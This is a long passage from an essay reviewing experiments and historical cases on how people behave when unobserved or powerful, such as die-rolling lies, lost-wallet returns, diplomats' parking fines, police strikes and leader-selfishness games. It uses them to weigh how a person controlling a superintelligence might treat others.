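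Concern for the recipient can't explain this. Suppose a dictator puts a weight of 0.5 on the recipient's welfare. If their interests conflict, she values the equal split at 7.5 and the selfish option at 6.5, so knowing the facts leaves her better off by 1. If their interests agree, she takes the $6 either way. The two cases are equally likely, so clicking is worth 0.5 to her on average, and it is free. Anyone who would choose the equal split for the recipient's sake should click. Someone who would choose it only to avoid feeling selfish has a reason not to click, because not knowing protects their self-image, as the rigged coin did in the experiments on moral hypocrisy.

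Some dictators may not have bothered to click. Grossman (2014), in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, found that far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to actively choose ignorance than when it was the default. So inertia is part of the explanation, but it doesn't explain why people are less often inert when they want to know something. Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, pooled 56 treatment effects from experiments of this kind, with about 6,500 participants. On average, 40 per cent avoided information they could easily have had. When people could avoid the information, they chose the kinder option about 16 percentage points less often than when the researchers told them the consequences.

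A 40 per cent rate of avoidance is striking when people could learn the facts with one click and being kind cost a dollar. Rulers usually have to work harder than that to learn what their orders do to people, because subordinates have reasons to hide bad news. Someone controlling a superintelligence could get a full description of an order's effects, but would still have to ask for it.

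## How honest are people when they cannot be caught or punished?

Keeping all the money in a dictator game may be stingy, but unlike lying or stealing, it breaks no rule. Someone who feels no duty to give money to a stranger may still feel bound not to cheat one. Honesty without the risk of exposure is hard to test, because if researchers can tell who lied, the liars are not safe from exposure.

### A die that nobody else sees

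*Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008) used an ordinary die to test whether people lie when they cannot be caught. Students in Zurich who had just finished another experiment each rolled a die in private and typed in the number. They earned 1 Swiss franc (then about $0.80) for a 1, 2 francs for a 2, and so on up to 5, but nothing for a 6. The experimenters stayed out of the room and told the students to roll several times to check that the die was fair, though only the first roll counted. Nobody could therefore prove that a particular student had misreported the roll.

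Lying shows up in the group's reports, because honest students would report each payoff about one time in six. The table gives the percentage of students who reported each payoff.

| Group | 0 francs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if everyone is honest | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 389 first-time players | 6 | 7 | 12 | 13 | 27 | 35 |
| 137 players whose reports nobody could trace | 7 | 9 | 10 | 18 | 24 | 33 |
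| 111 repeat players, first time | 12 | 10 | 14 | 13 | 21 | 32 |
| The same 111, second time | 5 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 25 | 52 |
| 34 people who chose a payoff without a die | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 85 |

For example, suppose that 600 people play, 40 report 0 francs and 210 report 5. Nobody gains by falsely reporting 0, so the 40 are probably honest people who rolled a 6. Honest people roll a 6 one time in six, so there must be about 240 of them. About 100 of the 600 will have rolled a 5, which leaves 110 false reports of 5. But people who always claim the maximum also roll a real 5 one time in six, so the 110 are five-sixths of that group, which totals 132. The other 228 people neither always tell the truth nor always claim the maximum. Some raise their number a little, and others may lie only after a bad roll.

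By this method, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimate that 39 per cent of first-time players were honest and at most 22 per cent lied as much as they could. The 39 per cent estimate is based on only 25 people who reported 0, so the true share could plausibly be from about 24 to 53 per cent. About half of the students who reported a 5 must have been lying, but there is no way to know which ones.

More than a quarter of the students reported a 4, more than honest rolls would produce. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suggest that these students gave up a franc to make their lie less obvious, much as Batson's participants used a coin flip to appear fair. Some may have wanted to avoid seeming greedy, but that motive is fairly weak. When 34 people could simply choose their payoff without having to lie, 29 took all 5 francs. Most students seem to have wanted the full sum and held back because they would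 have had to lie to get it.

Students lied about as much when the payoffs were tripled, and when any money they did not claim went to another participant. They also lied about as much when they took coins from an envelope and dropped the rest into a box, so that nobody could learn even what number they had claimed. Each group had about 80 to 140 people, so the comparisons could have missed small effects. Still, complete secrecy hardly affected honesty here, though it had sharply reduced generosity in Hoffman and colleagues' dictator game.

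Among the 111 people who happened to take part twice, the share who reported 4 or 5 francs rose from 52 to 77 per cent. By the same arithmetic, the honest share fell from about 70 to 27 per cent, and the share who lied as much as possible rose from about 18 to 42 per cent. The estimates of honesty are rough, since only 13 people reported 0 the first time and 5 the second. Some students may have feared detection the first time and learned that nothing happened, or a lie may be easier to tell the second time. In either case, a single observation of someone's honesty would be a poor guide to how they would behave if they faced the same temptation every day for years.

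Other researchers have repeated this task or similar ones many times. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-Telling*, combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's students took more. Honest reports would have earned them 2.50 francs on average, and maximal lying 5 francs. They took 3.52 francs, about 41 per cent of the possible gain.

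Abeler and colleagues also found that larger stakes made little difference to honesty, even when the most a person could gain rose from a few cents to about $50. This is encouraging, but in most of these experiments the money came from a university's research budget, and no participant had to face a victim. Participants probably held back mostly because they did not want to be liars, or to look like liars. That motive would not restrain a ruler who took things from people without deceiving them.

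Partial cheating also occurs outside the laboratory. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi describe a field study by Pruckner and Sausgruber in which customers took newspapers from a box and were expected to put the money in an attached cash-box. More than 30 per cent paid something, but the average payment was a third of the price.

### More money, more honesty

In the die task, people could tell themselves that no one was worse off, but a lost wallet has an owner whose name the finder knows. For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues turned in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. At the front desk of a bank, hotel, post office, museum, police station or similar place, a research assistant told an employee that he had found the wallet around the corner, asked the employee to take care of it, and left without giving a name or asking for a receipt. The wallet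 was a transparent case with a key, a grocery list and three business cards showing the owner's email address. Some wallets also contained local money worth $13.45, adjusted for local prices. The researchers then counted how many employees wrote to the owner within 100 days.

Employees reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with it. The rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15. The rates in those countries were 46 per cent with no money, 61 per cent with $13.45 and 72 per cent with $94.15.

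Few people predicted this. Cohn and colleagues asked 299 members of the public to predict the American results, with a bonus for accuracy. On average, they predicted that 73 per cent of empty wallets would be returned, but only 55 per cent of those with the most money. A group of 279 leading economists did a little better, predicting 69 and 66 per cent. In the experiment with electric shocks, most people expected others to be kinder than they were, but here the forecasters were, like Glaucon, too cynical about how money affects people.

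Fear of getting caught does not seem to explain the result. The effect of money was about the same whether or not colleagues, other bystanders or security cameras were present, and in the United States it did not vary meaningfully with state laws on lost property. An audit of some of the wallets found more than 98 per cent of the money still there, so employees were not returning the wallets and keeping the cash. People in surveys did not expect a bigger reward for returning more money.

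Cohn and colleagues explain the result with two internal constraints: concern for the owner and theft aversion, the dislike of seeing oneself as a thief. As evidence of concern for the owner, employees in the same three countries were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with a key than an otherwise identical one without, although the key was worthless to them. As evidence of theft aversion, survey respondents said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. The key made no reliable difference to that feeling.

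The psychological penalty produces more honesty as the money increases only if it grows faster than the gain. Suppose a hotel clerk would pay $5 to avoid writing the email. She counts each dollar the owner loses as 20 cents of her own, and the key is worth $10 to him.

- **No money:** ignoring the wallet saves her 5 and bothers her by 2, for a total of +3. She ignores it.
- **$13:** she would gain 13 and save 5, but the owner's loss of 23 counts as −4.6. If feeling like a thief counts as −1.1 for each dollar, that subtracts another 14.3, for a total of −0.9. She writes to him.
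- **$94:** the total falls to about −25, so she writes without hesitation.

If the feeling of being a thief stayed at −14.3 whatever the amount, keeping the $94 would be worth about +64 to her, and she would keep it. So the wallet results are evidence against List's suggestion that taking might feel equally bad at any amount, at least where the property clearly belongs to someone else. But $94 is the largest sum Cohn and colleagues tried, and nobody knows whether guilt rises as fast as the gain when the gain is a company or a country.

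The setting also helped. The employees worked at desks where looking after other people's things is often part of the job. Although they were much freer than usual from external constraints, they could not be sure that the owner would never come and ask.

### What an unreturned wallet means

Reporting rates by country ranged from 14 per cent, in China, to 76 per cent. Chinese researchers objected that the study had measured the use of email as well as honesty. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China and then went back to ask for the wallets. According to *Team sets record straight on Chinese citizens' honesty* (Yan, 2023), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, employees emailed only 27.4 per cent of the owners, but the researchers recovered 77.8 per cent of the wallets. Yang and colleagues argued that people in collectivist cultures, which stress the group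 over the individual, tend to keep a lost wallet safe for its owner instead of contacting them.

Cohn's team disputed the cultural explanation in *Additional Details for “A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures”*. Yang and colleagues' statistical model included a separate term for each city and a measure of collectivism that was the same for everyone in a city. The city terms already account for every difference between cities, so nothing is left for collectivism to explain, and its estimated effect depends on which city the software uses as a baseline. Changing the baseline turned a strongly positive effect into a strongly negative one. When Cohn's team removed the city terms, none of 4,400 versions of the model showed a significant link between collectivism and recovery.

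Zhang, Sun and colleagues answered in *Reply to Tannenbaum et al* (2023) that they had measured collectivism by province, not by city, and that their sample was too small to rule out a real link. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who had not studied the wider question, wrote in *A bizarre failure in the review process at PNAS* (2024) that the province-level measure had exactly the same flaw. The point about sample size is correct, but it also means the study can't support the cultural explanation.

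The two measures also capture different things. An employee who emails the owner acts unprompted, while one who hands the wallet to a person standing at the desk might have been keeping it safe all along, or might find it awkward and risky to refuse. At least half of the wallets in the Chinese study came back only after somebody asked. Cohn's team found that the Chinese researchers recovered the wallet with everything in it 88 per cent of the time when an employee had emailed and 64 per cent when the employee had not, so most employees who did not email still returned everything.

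Convenience also affects whether people return lost wallets. For *Randomized studies in China*, Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025) turned in 660 wallets in Beijing and Shanghai with a code that finders could scan to reach the owner through WeChat, the messaging app that most Chinese people use every day. Finders reported 59.3 per cent of them. In Cohn and colleagues' study, the Chinese rate for wallets without money was 7 per cent. Hung and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly because the experiments differed in several ways, but a gap this large makes it hard to treat the original ranking as a measure of honesty alone. Some people Hung and colleagues surveyed also suspected that a lost wallet might be a scam in which the "owner" would accuse the finder of taking money from it.

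Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues also used the wallets to test stated values against conduct for whole countries. In *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us About Social Capital?*, they compared reporting rates with eight survey measures. Where more people named "tolerance and respect for other people" among the most important qualities for children to learn, employees reported more wallets. A country one standard deviation above average on this answer had a reporting rate about 10 percentage points higher. Belief that most people can be trusted predicted the rates almost as well. But a measure of altruism, which combined people's stated willingness to give to good causes with how much of an imaginary €1,000 they said they would donate, did not significantly predict them.

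One reading is that respect for people outside one's own circle, close to what Schwartz calls universalism, is reflected in how people treat a stranger's property, while claims of generosity are not. But the comparison is between about 40 countries, and wealth or better government may explain both more tolerant answers and more returned wallets. The comparison is weak evidence about whether a tolerant person is more honest than her neighbour.

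### Diplomats who did not have to pay

For years, diplomatic immunity prevented New York from making United Nations diplomats pay their parking fines. The police could still write tickets and knew whose cars they were, so the diplomats could be caught but not punished. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Fisman and Miguel (2007) used the unpaid tickets to study how diplomats from different countries behaved when only their own norms restrained them.

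Diplomats from countries that rank as highly corrupt in international surveys ran up significantly more unpaid parking tickets. Between late 1997 and 2002, Kuwait's mission had about 250 unpaid tickets per diplomat, while the missions of Norway, Sweden and Britain had none. Corruption at home explained only part of the difference, since Kuwait was far from the most corrupt country on the list.

In 2002 New York City gained the right to confiscate the licence plates of diplomats who did not pay their parking tickets. Unpaid violations fell by about 98 per cent. Some of the drop may have come from diplomats paying tickets they would earlier have ignored, but a fall this steep means many people who had broken the rules hundreds of times could easily stop. Their home governments had not changed, and their values presumably had not changed either.

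The diplomats resemble a possible controller more than the students or clerks do, because governments had selected them for positions of trust. The Scandinavian missions' record is good evidence that norms can restrain educated officials for years without enforcement. But double-parking in Manhattan does limited harm to any one person, and a diplomat who blocks a driveway may still be honest with public money.

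Reputation was not entirely absent either, since a diplomat's colleagues could see where he parked. In some missions they probably disapproved of illegal parking, and in others they probably did it themselves. Reputation is the term R in the formula from the first section, and its sign depends on whose good opinion a person wants. Someone who answers only to companions with low standards may be morally worse off than someone nobody sees.

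### Cities without police

Immunity from parking fines removes one small penalty from a few hundred people. Now and then, most punishment disappears for an entire city.

On 7 October 1969, Montreal's police went on strike for a day. The psychologist Steven Pinker, then a teenager in the city who believed in anarchism, describes the result in *The Blank Slate* (2002). Robbers held up the first bank before noon and had robbed six by the end of the day, and looters struck about a hundred shops. Taxi drivers set fire to the garage of a limousine company that competed with them for airport passengers, and two people died in shootings. The army came in to restore order. Pinker writes that the day destroyed his political beliefs.

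In September 1944 the German occupiers arrested much of the Danish police force and deported about 2,000 of its members to concentration camps, leaving Copenhagen with only an unarmed watch for months. The Norwegian legal scholar Johannes Andenaes (1952), in *General Prevention*, reports that robberies in the city rose from about ten a month in 1943 to more than a hundred a month, and that thefts reported to insurers increased at least tenfold. Fraud and embezzlement did not seem to rise much. Andenaes's explanation is that the victims of those crimes usually know who did it. If he is right, people without police behaved worse mainly where they could stay anonymous. The war was also making the city poorer and more lawless, so the loss of the police may not explain all of the increase.

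The best figures come from the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Its military police, who patrol the streets and may not legally strike, stayed in their barracks for about three weeks in February 2017 while relatives blocked the gates. The press counted around 200 homicides, almost three times the usual number, even though the federal government sent in troops within days. Looters emptied shops, buses stopped running, and schools closed.

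The harm in these cases was severe, but very few people caused it. Even if a different person had committed each of the 200 killings in Espírito Santo, the killers would have been 1 in 20,000 of its roughly 4 million inhabitants. Even if 50 different people had looted each of the hundred shops in Montreal, the 5,000 looters would have been fewer than 1 in 200 of the city's population of over a million.

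Many of the remaining millions stayed indoors because they were afraid, so their restraint does not show that they were honest. A police strike also leaves many other external constraints in place. Those who went out could still meet a neighbour who recognised them or an armed shopkeeper, and they knew that the police would be back. Still, if Glaucon were right about nearly everyone, the first night without police should have brought far more looting than it did in any of these places.

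The small number of offenders is less reassuring than it seems because of the selection effect. When a city's police go on strike, the most ruthless people can act freely while everyone else stays indoors, and a struggle for control of a superintelligence might favour the same people.

### When equals can punish one another

Researchers can't choose when or where police strikes happen, so they can't use them to measure exactly how much of people's decency depends on punishment. Economists study this with the public goods game, in which the group does better if everyone contributes but each player does better by holding back.

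In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000), four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever contributed it. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32. If one keeps his 20 while the others contribute theirs, he ends up with 44 and the others get 24 each. If nobody contributes, each has 20.

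Each token put into the project leaves the contributor 0.6 worse off and the other three better off by 1.2 in total. If she cares only about her own payoff and the others' welfare, she will contribute when the weight *w* she puts on their welfare is more than 0.5. This is less demanding than the dictator game, where *w* had to be above 1.

In half of the rounds, players could also see what each of the others had contributed and spend some of their own tokens on punishment points. Each point cut the target's earnings from that round by a tenth. Players did not know one another's identities.

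| Groups | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New partners every round | 19% | 58% |
| Same partners throughout | 38% | 85% |

In public goods games without punishment, contributions started at a moderate level and shrank round by round. With punishment, they rose or held steady. This suggests that cooperation depends partly on a threat, but many players are willing to contribute as long as others do, and cut back once they see someone taking advantage of them. The threat keeps selfish players in line, which allows the others to go on being generous. Someone with unchecked authority would rarely need to worry about being taken advantage of, so the decline in these games may overstate how far their goodwill would fade.

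Players paid to punish free riders even in groups that changed every round, where they would gain nothing later because the free riders moved on to other partners. People evidently care enough about fairness to give up money to enforce it, and they may also enjoy the revenge.

That mixture of motives leads to different behaviour in different places. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, had students play a similar game in 16 cities, from Boston and Zurich to Muscat, Minsk and Chengdu. In every city, players punished those who contributed less than they did. In some cities they also often punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more, which the researchers call antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham and common in Athens, Riyadh and Muscat. One likely motive is revenge by free riders, who did not know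 who had punished them but could guess it was a generous player.

The effect on cooperation was large. When punishment was possible, students in Boston contributed about 18 of their 20 tokens on average, while students in Athens contributed fewer than 6. Antisocial punishment was more common where the rule of law was weak and where people surveyed were more willing to excuse tax evasion, fare dodging and false benefit claims. All the players were students, with only a few dozen to about a hundred from each city, so the results do not describe whole nations. But they do show that when people can punish others anonymously and at little cost, they may do so to enforce fairness in one place and out of spite in another.

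Schwartz and Bardi found that the value rankings of different nations correlate at about 0.9. Yet wallet reports varied fivefold between countries, and the diplomats' unpaid tickets ranged from none to hundreds each. These differences are hard to reconcile with the idea that people who rank values alike behave alike. Internal constraints operated nearly everywhere, but in most places they stopped only some people. Knowing that a future controller's compatriots put kindness first would reveal very little about whether such constraints would stop him.

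## Does power over others change how people behave?

Most participants in the experiments described so far could not make anyone else do anything. Sturm and Antonakis (2014), in *Interpersonal Power*, define power as "having the discretion and the means to asymmetrically enforce one's will over others". By this definition, people gain power when they have more options to choose from or when more people depend on their choice.

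In 1887 the British historian Lord Acton wrote that power tends to corrupt and that absolute power corrupts absolutely. If he was right, giving a kind person power would tend to make them less kind. But powerful people might behave badly for other reasons. Power may reveal what they were already like, since people who fear nobody have no need to pretend. It may also attract people who were selfish to begin with (a selection effect).

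Researchers can tell these explanations apart if they hand out power by lottery and also measure people's character before anyone has power.

| Hypothesis | What happens when a lottery hands out power | What future leaders are like beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Power corrupts | Most people behave worse, including kind ones | Like everyone else |
| Power reveals | Unkind people behave worse, and kind people as well as before or better | Like everyone else |
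| Power attracts | People behave much as they did before | Already less kind |

Records of real managers and ministers can't settle whether power changes how people behave because, as Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) point out in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, people who are already corrupt may be the ones who seek power.

Even when a lottery decides who gets power, it may be unclear why leaders behave worse. In the formula from the first section, power may have reduced *w*, the weight on other people's welfare, or *S*, the loss of self-image, which would be corruption in Acton's sense. But a leader with unchanged values may also behave worse because power has put a more tempting act within reach. One test would be to take the power away again. A leader whose concern for others had shrunk would probably go on behaving badly for a while, but one who had only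 given in to temptation would not.

### Supervisors with the power to fire

The psychologist David Kipnis ran an early experiment on this in 1972, which MacLellan (2013) describes in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*. In it, 28 students supervised a simulated task. Kipnis told half of them that they had institutional powers over their subordinates, such as changing their pay or firing them, while the others had to rely on persuasion. The workers were fictitious, so all the supervisors saw the same output.

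Almost all the students with extra powers used them. They also tried to influence the workers more often, thought less of the workers' performance, and preferred to keep their distance. When the work went well, they tended to credit their own orders rather than the workers' wish to do a good job.

With 14 students in each group, the experiment can't show how large these effects are. But the low opinion of the workers is plausible because, as Bénabou and Tirole argue, a threat casts doubt on the motives of people who comply. A controller whom everyone had to obey would have the same reason to doubt the whole population's motives, and might conclude that people do good only when forced.

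### Leaders with more followers and more options

Bendahan and colleagues tested power with real money, at a business school in Switzerland. In their first experiment they picked 162 of 478 students at random to act as leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how much the leader and the followers would earn, and the followers, who sat in the same room, had no say. A leader with one follower could choose from these options:

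| Option | Leader's points | Follower's points |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 |
| Even split | 210 | 210 |
| Selfish | 270 | 130 |
| Very selfish (only for some leaders) | 370 | 10 |

Some leaders had three followers instead of one. Their selfish option took the same 60 points in total but only 20 from each follower. Bendahan and colleagues estimated the chance that a leader would choose either selfish option.

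| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Both kinds of power led to more selfish choices, by about the same amount. The kind of power each person had was assigned at random, so selection can't explain the difference.

In the second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked 270 students which option a responsible leader should choose. About 81 per cent named the default, 16 per cent the even split and 3 per cent the selfish option. The students learned these results before the game began, so they knew the group's standard, which most of them had endorsed.

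A leader who cared only about their own points would not share that standard, and neither would one who cared only about their own points and the follower's welfare. Moving from the default to the even split takes 10 points from the leader and gives the follower 20, so the default is better only if *w*, the weight on the follower's points, is below 0.5. Moving from the default to the selfish option gives the leader 50 points and takes 60 from the follower, so the default is better only if *w* is above 0.83. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the students must have had something else in mind, perhaps that a leader deserves a modest bonus or that it is safest to leave things as they are.

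The game had 15 rounds. All 168 leaders started with one follower and the first three options. After five rounds, 72 of them received two more followers, and after another five they also received the very selfish option. The other 96 kept the same limited power throughout.

Of the leaders with limited power who had not called the selfish option responsible, 47 per cent never took it in the last ten rounds. Among those who gained power, the figure was only 19 per cent. Even the leaders who gained no power compare poorly with the poll, since more than half of them broke their own standard at least once. The leaders earned real money, could not be identified, and had stated their values about this same decision on the same day.

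### Changed values or a bigger temptation

The timing suggests that temptation was a large part of the cause. Bendahan and colleagues estimated the chance that a leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage. Among leaders who gained power, it was 20 per cent at the start, 25 per cent after the extra followers arrived and 39 per cent once the very selfish option was available. Only the second increase was too large to be due to chance. Among the other leaders, the figure stayed at 13 to 15 per cent.

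A leader with fixed values could behave this way. Suppose Nina gives her followers' welfare a weight of 0.6 and loses 20 points of self-image whenever she breaks the group's standard, no matter how badly. The selfish option gains her 50 points and takes 60 from the followers, so it is worth 50 − 36 − 20 = −6 to her, and she refuses it. The very selfish option gains her 150 points and takes 180 from the followers, so it is worth 150 − 108 − 20 = +22, and she takes it.

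This can't explain why extra followers made leaders more selfish in the first experiment, where the gain from the selfish option stayed the same. Bendahan and colleagues suggest that leaders may have felt they were doing less harm when the loss was spread over three people. They compare this to officials who raid public funds and take very little from each taxpayer. A controller could spread a loss over billions of people and take an enormous amount before any one of them suffered much.

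Having more followers may also change how leaders think. In *Does Power Corrupt the Mind?* (2019), a later experiment of the same type, leaders with more followers reasoned about moral questions in a less principled way, whereas leaders with more payment options simply behaved more selfishly. If this result is reliable, having more followers corrupts leaders to some extent in the way Acton meant, while having more options mainly lets them act more selfishly.

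Bendahan and colleagues propose an experiment that would better separate the effect of power itself from the effect of greater temptation. A leader would gain power over other people while keeping the same relationship with one original follower and the same options for treating them. If the leader began to treat that follower worse, a larger temptation could not be the reason.

### Does good character protect people?

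Several weeks before the second experiment, the leaders filled in a personality questionnaire that included an honesty scale. Those who scored high made fewer selfish choices at the start, but as they gained power, they became more selfish at about the same rate as the others. A separate game that measured how selfishly each student behaved before the experiment gave the same pattern. These results suggest that power did more than reveal the leaders' existing character.

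Bendahan and colleagues conclude that honesty did not shield leaders from corruption. This is right about the increase in corruption, but if honest leaders started out less corrupt and worsened at the same rate, they probably still did less harm at the end. Differences in how people respond to power are also hard to detect in a sample of 72, so the experiment could have missed some protective effect of honesty.

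Gaining power increased selfish choices more than twice as much among leaders with high testosterone as among those with low testosterone. This result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because research on power and hormones has a poor record. An earlier, much-publicised claim was that standing in an expansive "power pose" raises testosterone, but *Assessing the Robustness of Power Posing* (Ranehill, Dreber and colleagues, 2015) found no effect on hormones or willingness to take risks in a much larger sample.

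*Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) found that the effect of power depends on moral identity, which is how central being moral is to a person's sense of self. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity acted more in their own interest when they felt powerful, while people with a strong one acted less in it. The paper attributes this difference to attention, because feeling powerful made people with a weak moral identity less likely to notice that a situation raised a moral question and people with a strong one more likely to notice.

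If this is right, power widens the differences between people, and a good person might become a better one in office. It also fits the earlier finding that attitudes predict conduct best when social pressure is low. But Bendahan and colleagues had predicted, partly because of this work, that honesty would protect their leaders, and it didn't. The two teams measured different traits. DeCelles and colleagues also studied the experience of power, while Bendahan's leaders had real control over other people's pay. Tests of real control are more relevant to predicting how people with power over others will behave.

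### Experiments on feeling powerful

Psychologists who study power often ask participants to write about a time when they had power over someone else, then observe how they behave in an unrelated task. These studies don't give participants any actual power.

In the first experiment of *Power Increases Hypocrisy* (Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky, 2010), 61 Dutch students recalled having either high or low power. Half of them then judged whether it was acceptable to overstate travel expenses, and the other half rolled dice in private to determine how many lottery tickets they would receive. In the first group, students who had recalled high power judged cheating more harshly than those who had recalled low power. In the second group, they claimed more tickets. In three further experiments, students who felt powerful judged speeding, tax evasion or keeping a stolen bicycle more strictly when other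 people did it than when they did it themselves.

In the fifth experiment, students who recalled having power they felt entitled to were again easier on themselves than on others, while those who recalled having power they had not deserved were harder on themselves. Similarly, people in the dictator games kept much more when they believed they had earned the money.

These results, if reliable, bear directly on the gap between stated values and conduct, but one of the three researchers, Diederik Stapel, invented data for dozens of other papers. The Levelt Committee, which investigated his work at Tilburg University, examined this paper and did not mark it as fraudulent. Levelt (2013), the committee's chairman, reports that the investigators examined 137 of Stapel's publications and found fraud in 55 and serious evidence of fraud in another 10. A paper in neither group may still have problems.

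The hypocrisy paper would be weak evidence even if Stapel had never handled the data. Most of its groups had between 10 and 20 students, and several of the key differences were only borderline significant. The accepted manuscript also gives a total of 172 participants for the second, third and fourth experiments, although its statistics imply 188. That may be only a typing error, but the experiments should not be given much weight until others have repeated them.

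The wider record of such experiments is also mixed. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 106 effects from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants, and found that making people feel powerful had no significant overall effect on how helpful they were. The effect varied with whether others could see the behaviour, but not with how researchers made people feel powerful, and published and unpublished results did not differ significantly. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) reports that power can make people more helpful, including when helping does nothing for their standing. Pooled studies of unethical behaviour, by contrast, do find more of it among people with more power, though this could also be because people who behave unethically are more likely to gain power.

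A replication of a related 2009 paper by Lammers and Stapel found some of the reported effects on stereotyping but none of those on how readily people pursue rewards, according to FORRT's *Differentiating Social and Personal Power*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. In *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) argue that replications might fail because recalling power affects people only if the memory comes easily. This could be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since any failed replication can be attributed to memories that were hard to recall.

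The management researcher Foulk and his colleagues used this method in the workplace, following 108 managers in a variety of industries for ten working days. The managers began half of the days with an exercise that made them feel powerful and the other half with one that did not. The researchers compared how each manager treated others on the two kinds of day, and the results largely supported Acton's claim that power tends to corrupt. This design is better than most because it compares people with themselves, in their real jobs. But all the managers had power every day, so the experiment tested only the effect of making people who already have power think about it.

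The kind of power people have in mind may also matter. *Power corrupts, but control doesn't* distinguishes power over other people from control over one's own life, and links only power over others with aggression and exploitation. A person might therefore want security and independence without posing much danger to anyone. A controller would have both kinds of power and could not easily give up one while keeping the other.

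### The Stanford prison experiment

The Stanford prison experiment is the most famous evidence that power corrupts, but it is also among the least reliable. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo built a mock prison in a university basement and randomly assigned young men to be guards or prisoners. Some guards humiliated the prisoners and kept them from sleeping, and Zimbardo stopped the experiment after six days instead of the planned two weeks. He claimed that the guards had become cruel without any training, simply because of their role. By 2007, according to the University of Melbourne's *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed*, he was using the experiment to explain corporate fraud, military torture and genocide.

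The French researcher Thibault Le Texier studied the archives and interviewed participants for a 2018 book and a 2019 article, *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*. He found that the researchers had coached the guards, telling them what the experiment was meant to show and supplying many of the rules and punishments that Zimbardo later credited to the guards. In one recording, the student who played the warden presses a reluctant guard to be tougher. Several guards said afterwards that they had been acting, or trying to help the research.

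The guards were therefore in much the same position as Milgram's volunteers, with a scientist urging them on. Their behaviour is evidence about what people do under pressure from above, which a controller would not face. Even with that pressure, by Zimbardo's own account, only about a third of them were cruel. If the role alone had produced the cruelty, the others should have been cruel too.

The guards may also have been unusual before they arrived, since Zimbardo had recruited them with an advertisement for a study of prison life. In 2007 Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland ran a similar advertisement alongside one that didn't mention prison. People who answered the prison version scored higher on aggressiveness, authoritarianism and narcissism, and lower on empathy and altruism, than those who answered the other. Randomly assigning volunteers to be guards or prisoners can't correct for this,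 because these differences affect who volunteers in the first place.

### Who ends up in charge

Popular books often claim that psychopaths, people with little empathy or remorse, are common among executives. Much of the support comes from a 2010 study in which Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare assessed 203 American managers and professionals. About 4 per cent passed the usual threshold for psychopathy, compared with perhaps 1 per cent of the public. But that 4 per cent was only eight people, and companies had picked the participants for a management programme, so the true figure for executives could be much lower or higher.

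Larger samples suggest a weaker link between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. In 2019, Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé pooled 92 samples in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* and found a correlation of only about 0.07. Emily Grijalva and colleagues had found a correlation of about 0.16 for narcissism in 2015.

Correlations this small can still matter when very few people become leaders. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 becomes a leader, that both traits follow a bell curve, and that the correlations hold at every level. Then about 1.8 per cent of leaders would be among the most psychopathic 1 per cent of the population, and about 3.5 per cent would be among the most narcissistic 1 per cent. The great majority of leaders would be in neither group.

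Most of this research measures personality in people who already lead, so power could have changed them. In a 2020 study, Cameron Anderson and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing personality tests people had taken as students with how much power they had at work about 14 years later. Selfish, combative and manipulative students had gained no more power than the others. Intimidating colleagues helped them, but being less generous and having worse relationships held them back. Outgoing people did gain more power.

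In *How Do You Find a Good Manager?* (2024), Ben Weidmann and colleagues repeatedly assigned managers to teams at random and measured how well each team did. People who had volunteered to manage did worse than people chosen by lottery, partly because they overestimated their own social skills. The experiment measured competence, not kindness, but it suggests that eager candidates' opinions of their own fitness for power deserve little weight.

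These findings come mostly from ordinary workplaces, where a manager needs other people's cooperation and colleagues can complain or resign. Treating people badly held back Anderson's manipulative employees. Someone who took power by force, or through a technology that did the work of thousands of subordinates, would need far fewer people to like them, so these studies are not evidence that callousness would hold that person back.

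## How have rulers with unchecked power treated the people under them?

Nobody can run an experiment that gives one person unchecked authority over a whole population, so the evidence has to come from history. But writers can pick cases that suit their argument, such as Stalin to show that power corrupts or Marcus Aurelius to show that rulers can be benevolent.

Leopold II of Belgium is a fairer test than most rulers because he ruled two populations at once. He was king of the Belgians from 1865 to 1909, under a constitution and alongside an elected parliament. From 1885 to 1908 he also owned the Congo Free State, a territory more than 70 times the size of Belgium, where no parliament could overrule him. His character alone can't explain why he treated the two populations so differently.

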